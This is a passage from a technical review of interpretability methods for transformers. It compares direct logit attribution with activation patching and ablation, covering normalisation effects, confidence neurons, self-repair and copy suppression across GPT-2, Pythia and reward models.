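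*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* concludes that the softmax in attention and the nonlinear activation in the MLPs must be the main remaining causes of the error. This fits the task, where exchanging two names can move a head's attention almost entirely from one position to another. When a softmax output is already close to 0 or 1, its gradient is nearly zero and predicts hardly any of that movement.

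A second reason may be that attribution patching had less to gain, because a gradient taken through the normalisation already includes the response of the scale, at least for small changes, while direct logit attribution ignores it. The test also patched the whole stream, where the approximation was already known to do badly. Patches of single heads are much smaller, and normalisation could account for a different share of their error.

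### Neurons that act through the scale alone

For most components, the fixed scale distorts the contribution that attribution reports, but for one group of neurons it hides nearly the whole effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The neurons are in the last MLP layer and have unusually large output weights, but they hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so these weights should have shrunk if they did nothing.

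These confidence neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, write in directions that have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional stream. Writing in them makes the stream vector longer without favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides by a larger scale, which shrinks all the logit differences in proportion. If a neuron raises the scale by 5 per cent, a lead of 4.2 becomes a lead of 4.0. The model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order. Attribution gives the neuron a contribution of about zero, and the whole effect is in the first term of the formula for the change in logit.

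To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the model's loss, both with the scale recomputed and with it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six confidence neurons they differed greatly, and in some cases the change with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the change with a recomputed one. The researchers also found confidence neurons in LLaMA2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Pythia models.

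The GPT-2 models without normalisation are a further test because they keep the confidence neurons but lack the division those neurons are supposed to work through. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons, with the same large weights, in all their versions of GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, replacing all three with their averages lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, by over 3 per cent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 per cent. In the model without normalisation, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

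This strongly supports the mechanism, but fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons, and the researchers have no good explanation for that. They also found that the neurons matter much less in the larger GPT-2 models.

Ignoring changes in the normalisation scale is harmless when tracing which token a model chooses, because dividing all the logits by the same scale cannot change their ranking. It matters when explaining the model's confidence, because both a list of attributed contributions and an ablation with frozen normalisation would leave out some of the neurons with the largest effect.

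### How far the altered model can stand in for the original

An attribution that is exact in the altered model is not necessarily exact for the original. Baroni and colleagues suggest using their versions as proxies for the originals, but with caution, because the internals are similar and not identical.

GPT-2 Medium became considerably more confident without normalisation. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons cannot be the only cause of the differences between models with and without normalisation, because disabling the top three in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small brought its entropy to the level of the model without normalisation but left a difference of about 0.06 in loss.

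The first token's vector is also much shorter in the altered model. Its length stays between about 300 and 500, whereas in the original GPT-2 Medium it grows to about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Many heads put their spare attention on the first token, and the share of heads that give it at least 30 per cent of their attention dropped from 55 to 45 per cent. Some heads therefore attend differently in the altered model, which is a reason to check a circuit found in one version before assuming it holds in the other.

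Without normalisation, GPT-2 XL also fails severely on rare inputs. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, against 2.4 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused nearly all of the increase. They contained characters, such as tabs, that were absent from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on individual tokens reached the millions. Normalisation would have limited the growth of the residual stream at those tokens.

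The altered models are most useful for exploring. A researcher can look for a circuit in one of them, where contributions to the logits are exact, then test the proposed heads by patching the original GPT-2. Researchers who train their own small models can leave normalisation out from the start, as *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does for models that learn arithmetic. With RMSNorm, those models showed the same qualitative patterns, but the differences between them were smaller and ablations separated the components less cleanly.

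It is unclear whether any of this applies to current language models. Baroni and colleagues began work on Pythia but ran out of time. They originally concluded in their abstract that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim that these models can do without it at inference. In the accompanying slides, Baroni, Khara and colleagues list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question.

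## Pythia and GPT-2 XL: why removing a head often costs less than its attributed contribution

Removing name mover 9.9 from GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.63, although the head had contributed 2.99. Rushing and Nanda measured gaps of this kind on ordinary text in several families of models, using a definition that applies to any head:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's attributed contribution

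Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The experimenter replaces the head's output with the output it produces on unrelated text, which on average contributes almost nothing, so the head's own contribution changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair is the net change in everything except the head's own contribution. Some later components may have relied on the head and do worse without it, while others compensate. If the dependent components lose 0.4 and the rest of the model gains 0.7, the self-repair is also 0.3. When the losses outweigh the gains, the logit falls by more than the head contributed, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. A self-repair of zero can therefore result from large changes that cancel. The definition is also little use for heads that work indirectly, such as the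 S-inhibition heads, because they have almost no direct contribution to repair.

### From whole layers to single heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, a layer's attributed contribution to the answer's logit was larger than the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, attention layer 20 contributed much more. The other attention layers hardly changed, and several MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a cause of the backup heads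 in GPT-2 small, so dropout cannot be the only cause of such redundancy.

To test whether the earlier results were specific to whole layers and factual prompts, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile. The effect of removing a head was often smaller, on average, than the head's contribution. This held even in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can compensate because Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel. Other sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B showed the same pattern, mostly in their later layers. Since a typical head contributes little to most tokens, Rushing and Nanda focused, for each head, on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most.

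The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. When either of two late heads in Pythia-410M was removed, the model clearly compensated on average. But on some tokens it barely compensated, and on others it overcompensated, predicting the right token more strongly without the head. A third head, L20H14, made sizeable contributions that had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. An average repair rate is therefore not enough to calculate the loss from removing a head on a particular prompt, even when the head's contribution there is known.

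### Neurons that stop erasing

Part of the repair comes from later neurons that had been counteracting the head's contribution. Removing the head also removes this counteraction, as with L0H2 and the heads that erase its output in GELU-4L. Rushing and Nanda call the effect anti-erasure.

To study how neurons compensate for a missing head, researchers ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the final MLP layer. They selected the tokens on which that MLP compensated most for the ablation, then found the neuron that compensated most on each token. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered that logit less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole almost always favoured the correct token, so attribution by layer would have missed the neuron's negative contribution.

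A few neurons account for a large share of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least a tenth of head L30H8's contribution on more than 40 per cent of the selected tokens, though the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons involved vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Roughly 40 per cent of the neurons in a layer also changed slightly, with many of the changes cancelling, so the few large responses are only part of the layer's response.

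The normalisation scale supplies another part of the repair, which Rushing and Nanda estimate at possibly 30 per cent of the head's contribution. They divided the repair due to the scale by the head's contribution on each token, set negative results to zero and results above 100 per cent to 100, and averaged. In Pythia-160M the scale fell on 91 per cent of the selected tokens, but that figure measures only how often it helped.

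This is a rough estimate, as they acknowledge. The same average could come from a 30 per cent repair on every token, or from complete repair on three tokens in ten and none on the others. They also call the figure a share of the head's contribution in one place and a share of the self-repair in another. If a head contributes 1.0 and self-repair restores 0.6, with 0.3 of that 0.6 coming from the scale, then the scale accounts for 30 per cent of the contribution but half of the repair.

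### An exact account of the loss

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, avoid such ratios by adding up the changes in logits. They use the indirect-object task and remove "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much as the name movers do. Their identity is

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

and its terms have the following meanings:

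- The harm is the fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.
- The deficit is the fall in the removed heads' own contributions. If the experimenter sets their outputs to zero, it equals the sum of their attributed contributions in the ordinary run.
- The release is the amount by which copy-suppression heads lower the right name's lead less than before.
- The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, including any retrieval heads still in place.
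- The normalisation term is the change in the score that remains when every contribution uses the scale of the ordinary run.

Each of the last four terms can be positive or negative. Release, backup and normalisation together make up the repair, so a negative value in one of them adds to the harm.

A copy-suppression head attends back to the token that the model is about to predict and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues first described this behaviour in GPT-2 small's head 10.7, which is classed as a negative name mover in the indirect-object circuit. Such a head finds its target through the prediction already in the residual stream. If the name movers have written "Mary" at the last position, the head attends to "Mary" earlier in the sentence and writes against it. Gupta and colleagues cite a test in which McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to the head's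 input with a baseline. The head then attended about equally to both names. Lowering both logits by similar amounts hardly changes the difference between them, so removing the name movers also removes most of the suppression.

The identity holds by construction, so the total is exact apart from small numerical errors. The division between release and backup is less certain because it depends on which heads count as copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues chose them from the weights alone, using 2,048 random tokens. A head scored highly if attending to a token strongly lowered that token's logit and if a prediction of the token made the head attend to it.

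### GPT-2 XL with ten heads removed

Gupta and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the ten retrieval heads that contributed most to the score in GPT-2 XL, excluding copy-suppression heads. The score fell by 0.97 logits less than the heads' attributed contribution.

| Source of repair | Logits | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Release of suppression | 0.32 | 33% |
| Backup response | 0.51 | 53% |
| Normalisation | 0.14 | 14% |
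| Total | 0.97 | 100% |

Before any heads were removed, the copy-suppression heads lowered the right name's lead by 0.41 logits, about 9 per cent of the final lead. Removing the ten heads released more than three quarters of that suppression. However many heads are removed, release can restore little more than 0.41 logits unless the suppressors start to raise the lead, as head 10.7 did in GPT-2 small when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers. The backup response has no such limit, and with twenty or more heads removed it was at least twice as large as the release. With the largest sets removed, the deficit exceeded the original lead, yet the model still gave the right name a higher logit on average.

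Setting a head to zero is a drastic change, which might itself cause some of the repair. Gupta and colleagues therefore also damaged heads without removing them. In Pythia-410M, they rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads still worked, but their contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model made up about two thirds of the loss.

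### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues estimated what happens when each Pythia model loses 0.5 logits of contribution from its retrieval heads. Removing the ten largest heads from each model would not be a fair comparison, because those heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model. Pythia suits this comparison because its models were trained on the same data in the same order. In the 410M model, the repair was about 0.55 logits, so the right name's lead ended up slightly larger than before the removal. In the 12B model, the repair was only about 0.12 logits, so the lead shrank by 0.38.

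They chose the heads and the strength of the damage, then repeated the experiment on 2,000 new prompts with a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The table shows their results in logits and the share repaired, calculated from those results.

| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
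| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage and the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half, which looks more like a step than a steady decline. In the 410M model, the repair came mainly from release. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost none of it did, and other heads made up the difference. Since those two models still repaired the damage fully, a loss of copy suppression can't explain the whole trend. However, Gupta and colleagues took the two highest-scoring heads in every model as its copy-suppression heads, so in these two models they may have picked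 heads that suppress little.

Their explanation for the decline in release is that small models overshoot. They applied the logit lens after each layer and found that the right name's lead rises above its final value and then falls back in the four smaller models, but is highest at the output in the 6.9B and 12B models. Small models may need suppression to correct the overshoot, which leaves more suppression to release when the retrieval heads fail. In the ordinary run, suppression reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The evidence is limited. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training, but nobody intervened on either. The overshoot also disappears from the average if the score compares the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name.

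The larger models still have backup heads. Gupta and colleagues took the heads that had compensated most and fixed their outputs at the values from the ordinary run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. In the 12B model, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88, even though the other heads' net response had been only 0.07. The backup in this model involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include changes that partly cancel, but they did not test this. When they also fixed the copy-suppression heads, the harm reached 1.02, more than the 0.85 that the removed heads had contributed, so the remaining responses were making the harm worse.

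These results suggest that the gap between attribution and ablation narrows as models grow. Judging by ablation alone, these heads do nothing useful in the 410M model, although they contributed 0.8 logits. In the 12B model, the effect of ablating them is about two thirds of their attributed contribution. Someone who tests a method on a small model could conclude that attribution greatly exaggerates the effect of heads, then find that the two methods roughly agree in a larger model.

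The trend comes from one task with templated sentences and from one trained model of each size. Gupta and colleagues compared sizes mainly in Pythia and otherwise only in OPT, and both families are several years old. In OPT, the share of the damage that reached the output after rounding to 4 bits rose from 41 per cent at 125 million parameters to 98 per cent at 6.7 billion. They found the same sources of repair in the newer Llama 3.1 8B but did not compare sizes in that family. Size is unlikely to be the only factor, since the two largest contributors in Chinchilla 70B had total effects well below their attributed contributions, though on a different task and with a different kind of patch.

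### Repair, or opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units already oppose the signal in the ordinary run, in proportion to its strength. When an experimenter weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too, so the output falls by less than expected. On this account, later components don't need to detect a loss and respond to it, as the terms "repair" and "backup" suggest. An ablation measures only one point of this response, so it can't distinguish a proportional response from a unit that switches on after a loss.

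To see more of the response, they varied the signal in steps. Their task was to judge statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core. They then set the core to values between and beyond those it takes on the two statements, and described each value v by a dose

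λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the statement in question.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. An activation of 6 is a dose of +1, the ordinary state. An activation of 4 is a dose of 0, which carries no information about truth, and an activation of 2 is a dose of −1, the full opposite. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Researchers who compare ablation results may therefore be comparing very different changes to the signal.

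At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of later units, most of them neurons, by replacing a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the verdict's lead fell. Later components could respond, so this measures a total effect and not an attributed contribution. They found that the contribution E of a unit roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

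The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is its sensitivity to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an own value of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. It lowers the correct verdict's lead by 0.79 in the ordinary run and by 0.39 when the core is neutral, and has almost no effect when the core is fully reversed. Moving the core from its ordinary state to neutral therefore looks like a repair of 0.40, but the neuron is only lowering the lead by less.

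### Tests of the linear law

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units after the core. Of the 68 with a reliable slope, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions depend on how the researchers chose the units, which was by whether each one promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. They fitted a line to each unit's responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new values with a typical error of 9 per cent of the unit's range and explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

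The weights alone also partly indicated a unit's sensitivity. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment did not predict the exact slope or its sign, and it predicted the units' contributions in the ordinary run about as well as it predicted steepness.

Ahmad and colleagues also tried the law on the indirect-object circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed it, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, seven times the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, at first seemed to be an exception because its response was curved. When they changed 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled, because 10.7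 had been masking most of that response.

These tests are evidence against sharp thresholds, but they don't show that the response is exactly linear. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well, and a quadratic curve did clearly better than the line. When the core went beyond full reversal, the responses levelled off. Ablations often fall in that region, which limits what the law can predict about them. Replacing the output of head 9.6 with its average puts 40 per cent of the sentence pairs outside the range where the law holds, compared with 8 per cent for head 9.9.

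A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer in the ordinary run. One attention unit in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it ordinarily adds 0.22 to the correct verdict's lead and would add more if the core weakened. Ahmad and colleagues still class it as a counterweight. In every such case, the unit is sensitive to the core before the ablation, but this sensitivity need not appear as a negative contribution in a list of attributions.

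The linear law explains copy suppression much better than it explains backup heads. Backup head 10.10 in GPT-2 small has a slope of only −0.02, so making the core neutral should raise its contribution by about 0.02. In TransformerLens, removing name mover 9.9 entirely raised the attributed contribution of 10.10 by about 0.8. The two experiments use different measures and prompts, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more likely reason is that the dose changes which names the core writes but doesn't stop it from writing names. At the neutral dose, it writes an even mixture of both. If 10.10 responds to the absence of any copied name, it would respond little until an ablation removes the core's output altogether.

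Other evidence distinguishes backup heads from copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads in Pythia. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed less, but the backup heads barely responded. The backup heads had responded when the retrieval heads were removed from the whole model, so they seem to react to changes elsewhere in the computation.

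Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that once the earliest one has done it, a signal in the stream keeps the later ones from repeating it. They call this iterative inference. In support, they found that the backup name movers start copying names when they receive the stream that the regular name movers read, and that one head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when they added its own output to its input. They also mention that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against a general rule.

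Ahmad and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They have good evidence that many later units respond smoothly to the signal they receive, and that what looks like repair is often a weakening of existing opposition. It is much less clear that this explanation covers the heads that take over a removed head's function.

### Why 4.5 per cent and 30 per cent need not conflict

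Ahmad and colleagues also report that renormalisation explains at most 4.5 per cent of the response they audited. Rushing and Nanda attribute 30 per cent to it, but the two figures measure different quantities. Ahmad and colleagues asked how much of the change in one neuron's contribution could come from a change in the scale that multiplies it. Rushing and Nanda measured how much the scale offsets the loss of a head by enlarging the rest of the logit.

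Rescaling the final stream can barely change a neuron's contribution yet change a logit by a large fraction of what a head contributes. In Llama-3-8B, reversing the core on true statements enlarged everything in the final stream by 2.3 per cent. The neuron that Ahmad and colleagues audited had contributed −0.04, so rescaling would change its contribution by −0.001. The observed change was +0.06, so the effect of rescaling was far too small to explain it and had the opposite sign. But if the same 2.3 per cent applied to a logit of 10, it would add 0.23, nearly half the contribution of a head that had added 0.5.

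The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, which lowers the normalisation scale. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with a value from the opposite statement, which need not shorten the stream. At strong doses the replacement often lengthened the stream, so normalisation shrank the later units' contributions. They accept that normalisation contributes to repair after a deletion and that their audit does not cover this case. The audit was small, with one neuron and 50 pairs of statements in each of three models. The maximum share of 4.5 per cent came from the most extreme dose, and the largest at full reversal was 0.6 per cent.

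Gupta and colleagues' results are closer to Rushing and Nanda's question, because they also removed heads and looked at the whole output. They report that normalisation accounted for 14 per cent of the repair in GPT-2 XL and between 3 and 18 per cent in the six Pythia models. Figures below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent are expected, because Gupta and colleagues scored the difference between two names' logits, while Rushing and Nanda scored a single logit, which rescaling can enlarge more.

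### Which number states a head's importance

Attribution is the better measure of which heads wrote the answer on a given prompt, because a head that the model could replace still helps write the answer in the ordinary run, even if ablating it causes only a small loss. Ablation can mislead here, as it does in the 410M Pythia model. Removing that model's retrieval heads slightly raised the score, but when Gupta and colleagues kept the suppressors and backup heads from responding, the score fell by 0.73, close to the 0.80 that the retrieval heads had contributed. Attribution should still be corrected for erasure and for contributions that don't depend on the prompt.

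Ablation measures what the model would lose without a head better than attribution does, because it includes the response of the other components. This is useful if, for example, an engineer wants to prune or compress the head. The ablation should resemble the planned change as closely as possible, because rounding a head's weights, replacing its output with an average and setting that output to zero can produce different responses. All the heads that the engineer plans to change should be ablated together, since each of two heads may seem dispensable only because the other is still there.

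A researcher deciding whether a head belongs in a circuit needs to know whether it matters, but not exactly how much. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is less of a problem for this purpose, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even after later components offset some of their effect. That argument fails where the repair is complete, as it was on average in the three smaller Pythia models. A head with a large contribution and a small ablation effect should therefore stay in the circuit until the researcher has measured its effect again with the later components held fixed.

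## Reward models and other tasks in which the two methods rank components differently

When Gupta and colleagues removed a group of heads from the 12B Pythia model, the score fell by about two thirds of what those heads had contributed. They had chosen the heads beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether attribution and patching would have picked the same ones. Testing that requires scoring every component with both methods and comparing the rankings.

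Spearman's rank correlation is the usual summary of how well the two methods' rankings agree. Each method ranks the components by the absolute value of their scores. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The two methods can have a low correlation even when both are correct. In the toy example with an embedding and heads A, B and C, every number is exact, yet the rank correlation between the clean-run attributions and the total effects is 0. Subtracting the corrupted run's attributions gives both methods the same reference point and raises the correlation to 0.39. Also leaving out head A, which acts only through B, raises it to 1.

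### A model with a single output

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer one score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to train a language model. The score is the dot product of the normalised final residual stream and a single weight vector, plus a constant.

Attribution is simpler in a reward model than in a language model because a reward model has a single output direction instead of one for every token. Researchers don't have to choose a wrong token to subtract. But training depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers, so a single score means little, and researchers compare a preferred answer with a rejected one. They use the same pair for the clean and corrupted runs in patching.

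*reward-lens* applies both methods to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers, or 64 components counting each attention layer and each MLP as one. For one pair of answers in each of three categories, the experiment ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced each component's output in turn with its output on the rejected answer, and recorded how much the score changed. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of these changes and the sizes of the attributions.

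| Category | Skywork: correlation | Skywork: p-value | ArmoRM: correlation | ArmoRM: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |

No correlation is higher than 0.125. Four of the six are negative, including all three with a p-value below 0.05. (The paper's own caption counts three negative and two significant, which doesn't match its rows.)

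On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the two methods ranked components at opposite ends of the network highest. The last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the model had the largest patching effects.

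The attribution evidence for this result is strong. In each category, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs. The patching evidence comes from only one pair per category. The p-values treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show whether the result would hold on another pair. One extreme component can also change the correlation. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, an ordinary correlation, which uses the scores rather than their ranks, is 0.42 with a p-value of 0.0005.

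Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair, while attribution took ten seconds. That explains why the experiment did not cover every pair, but twenty pairs per category would have taken only about 30 hours per model.

### Which tokens the patch changed

The paper attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths compensate when one of them changes. This can't be right for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the output weights come after it, so no other component can compensate. Swapping its output at the final token must change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two answers, apart from rescaling by the normalisation.

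A more likely explanation is that the two methods covered different tokens. Attribution used only the final token, from which the model computes the score. Patching replaced a component's output at every position up to the length of the shorter text. If the rejected answer was shorter, patching did not replace the component's output at the final token of the preferred answer. Patching the last MLP would then have had no effect, because no attention layer comes after it to carry a change from the other tokens to the final one. Changes to the MLPs just before it could have reached the final token through only one or two attention layers.

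If the rejected answer was longer, the final token received an output from partway through that answer. This could have had a large effect, but it would not have properly tested the last MLP's contribution either. The last MLP could also have had a small effect because it writes nearly the same vector at the end of both answers. In that case, its large attribution would have to come from one answer alone, not from the difference between the two.

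The huge effects of the early layers also need careful interpretation. Copying the first MLP's output at nearly every token is close to replacing each word with the word at the same position in the other answer. In the helpfulness category, Skywork's scores for the two answers differ by 6.4 on average, and this patch changed the score by almost five times that amount. Replacing the whole text would change the score by exactly the difference between the two answers, so the much larger effect suggests that the patch garbled the input instead of making the preferred answer resemble the rejected one.

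The library also computes attributions along a different direction from the one that determines the score, because it projects each component onto the raw output weights and leaves out the gain of the final normalisation. ArmoRM has no single such direction. It scores 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, but the library takes a plain average of the 19.

The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that attribution is inaccurate for reward models. A fairer test would patch only the final token, use the difference between the two answers' attributions, and include many more pairs. Early layers would still score low on both measures at the final token if they act mainly at other tokens.

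### Heads that matter for every choice

Some components may have large patching effects only because the model needs them for everything. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, measured how common this is among the 1,600 attention heads of Qwen3-14B. The model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, choosing from 5,651 codes in the prompt. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each step in choosing a code is a single token.

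The measure was the logit difference between the chosen token and all of its competitors together. Saha Roy first picked out candidate heads with a gradient-based estimate similar to attribution patching, then replaced each candidate's output with its average over the text and recorded how much the measure fell. As a control, Saha Roy ran the same procedure at places in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, and treated a random letter as the correct answer. The procedure still classed 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful, together more than a third of the heads in the model.

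Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's control score and ranked the heads by what remained. The table shows how ablating 40 heads together, and copying their outputs into another patient's summary, affected the choice of a code's first letter.

| Heads | Share of the lead lost on ablation | Share restored by patching |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| Bottom 40 | 0.89 | −0.30 |
| Random 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

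A loss above 1 means that the model no longer prefers the letter it wrote. Ablating the bottom 40 did nearly as much damage as ablating the top 40, because the bottom group includes heads with large effects on almost any output. However, copying the bottom group's outputs into another summary did not restore the original choice, so those heads keep the model working but don't carry the information about which letter to write.

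Skywork's first MLP may be a similar case. A control score from a pair of answers that the model rates equally would show how much of the 30.31 is related to helpfulness.

In the same model, the ranking of heads also depends on which tokens the experimenter patches. Saha Roy cut the model's written reasoning short and forced it to name a code early. For 36 per cent of the codes, the right first letter was already available at some point in the reasoning, typically seven tokens before the model wrote it. None of the eight most important heads at that earlier point were among the eight most important when the model wrote the letter.

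Ablating 16 of the early-acting heads over the earlier tokens removed 1.32 times the forced answer's lead, while ablating 16 of the late-acting heads there removed 0.16 times the lead. At the tokens where the model had to give the forced answer, the figures were 0.48 for the early-acting heads and 1.01 for the late-acting heads. Attribution at the letter would miss what the early-acting heads write, since they write it at other tokens. Patching only that token would probably miss most of it too.

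Those earlier heads seem to make the letter available without determining the choice. When Saha Roy ablated them but left the rest of the written reasoning in place, the lead at the actual letter fell by only 0.23 times as much as it did at the forced answer.

### The size of a circuit built from a ranking

Turning a ranking of components into a circuit requires choosing a cutoff. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tried this in a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The model's encoder reads the points, and its decoder writes the formula symbol by symbol.

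One paper looks for the encoder components that a model needs to write a given symbol, such as "sin". Its main method tests many subsets at once and repeatedly modifies the most promising ones, favouring small subsets that preserve the model's accuracy. For "sin", it found a circuit of 57 of the encoder's roughly 117 components. A second circuit, built from what the paper calls direct logit attribution, needed almost all the components, and restoring the first 50 on its list brought no improvement.

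The paper uses the name "direct logit attribution" for patching out one component at a time and measuring the fall in the symbol's logit, which is a total effect. Its result is therefore not evidence against direct logit attribution in the usual sense, which would not work here. The encoder has its own residual stream, and the decoder reads the encoder's output through attention, so no encoder component has a term in the decoder's final sum.

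The experiment shows how hard it is to build a circuit from individual scores, whichever method produces them. Van Breda and Acar measured each component's effect with the rest of the model intact. They then patched every component in an encoder and restored components in order of those effects. That order is unreliable when components depend on one another or can replace one another, so restoring the first fifty may have no effect.

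Choosing a circuit by attributed contributions has the same weakness, because they also come from an intact run. The problem was less severe in Chinchilla, where patching the 45 largest contributors together recovered most of the model's performance, although the effects of patching them one at a time matched their attributions poorly.

In the symbolic-regression study, Van Breda and Acar let accuracy fall by at most ten percentage points, or set a similar limit on the logit. They concede that this threshold is arbitrary and that another could give a circuit of a very different size. The size also depended on the replacement values and the measure of success. Across those choices, their main method found circuits of between 47 and 84 components for the logarithm symbol. The number of components in a circuit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

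### An argument for preferring attribution

Patching can make a component appear to do a job that it doesn't do. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue this in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, which studies prompts whose examples contradict each other. In one task, the prompt contains lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and the model must work out that the question mark stands for addition. The researchers then change one example to fit subtraction or multiplication instead.

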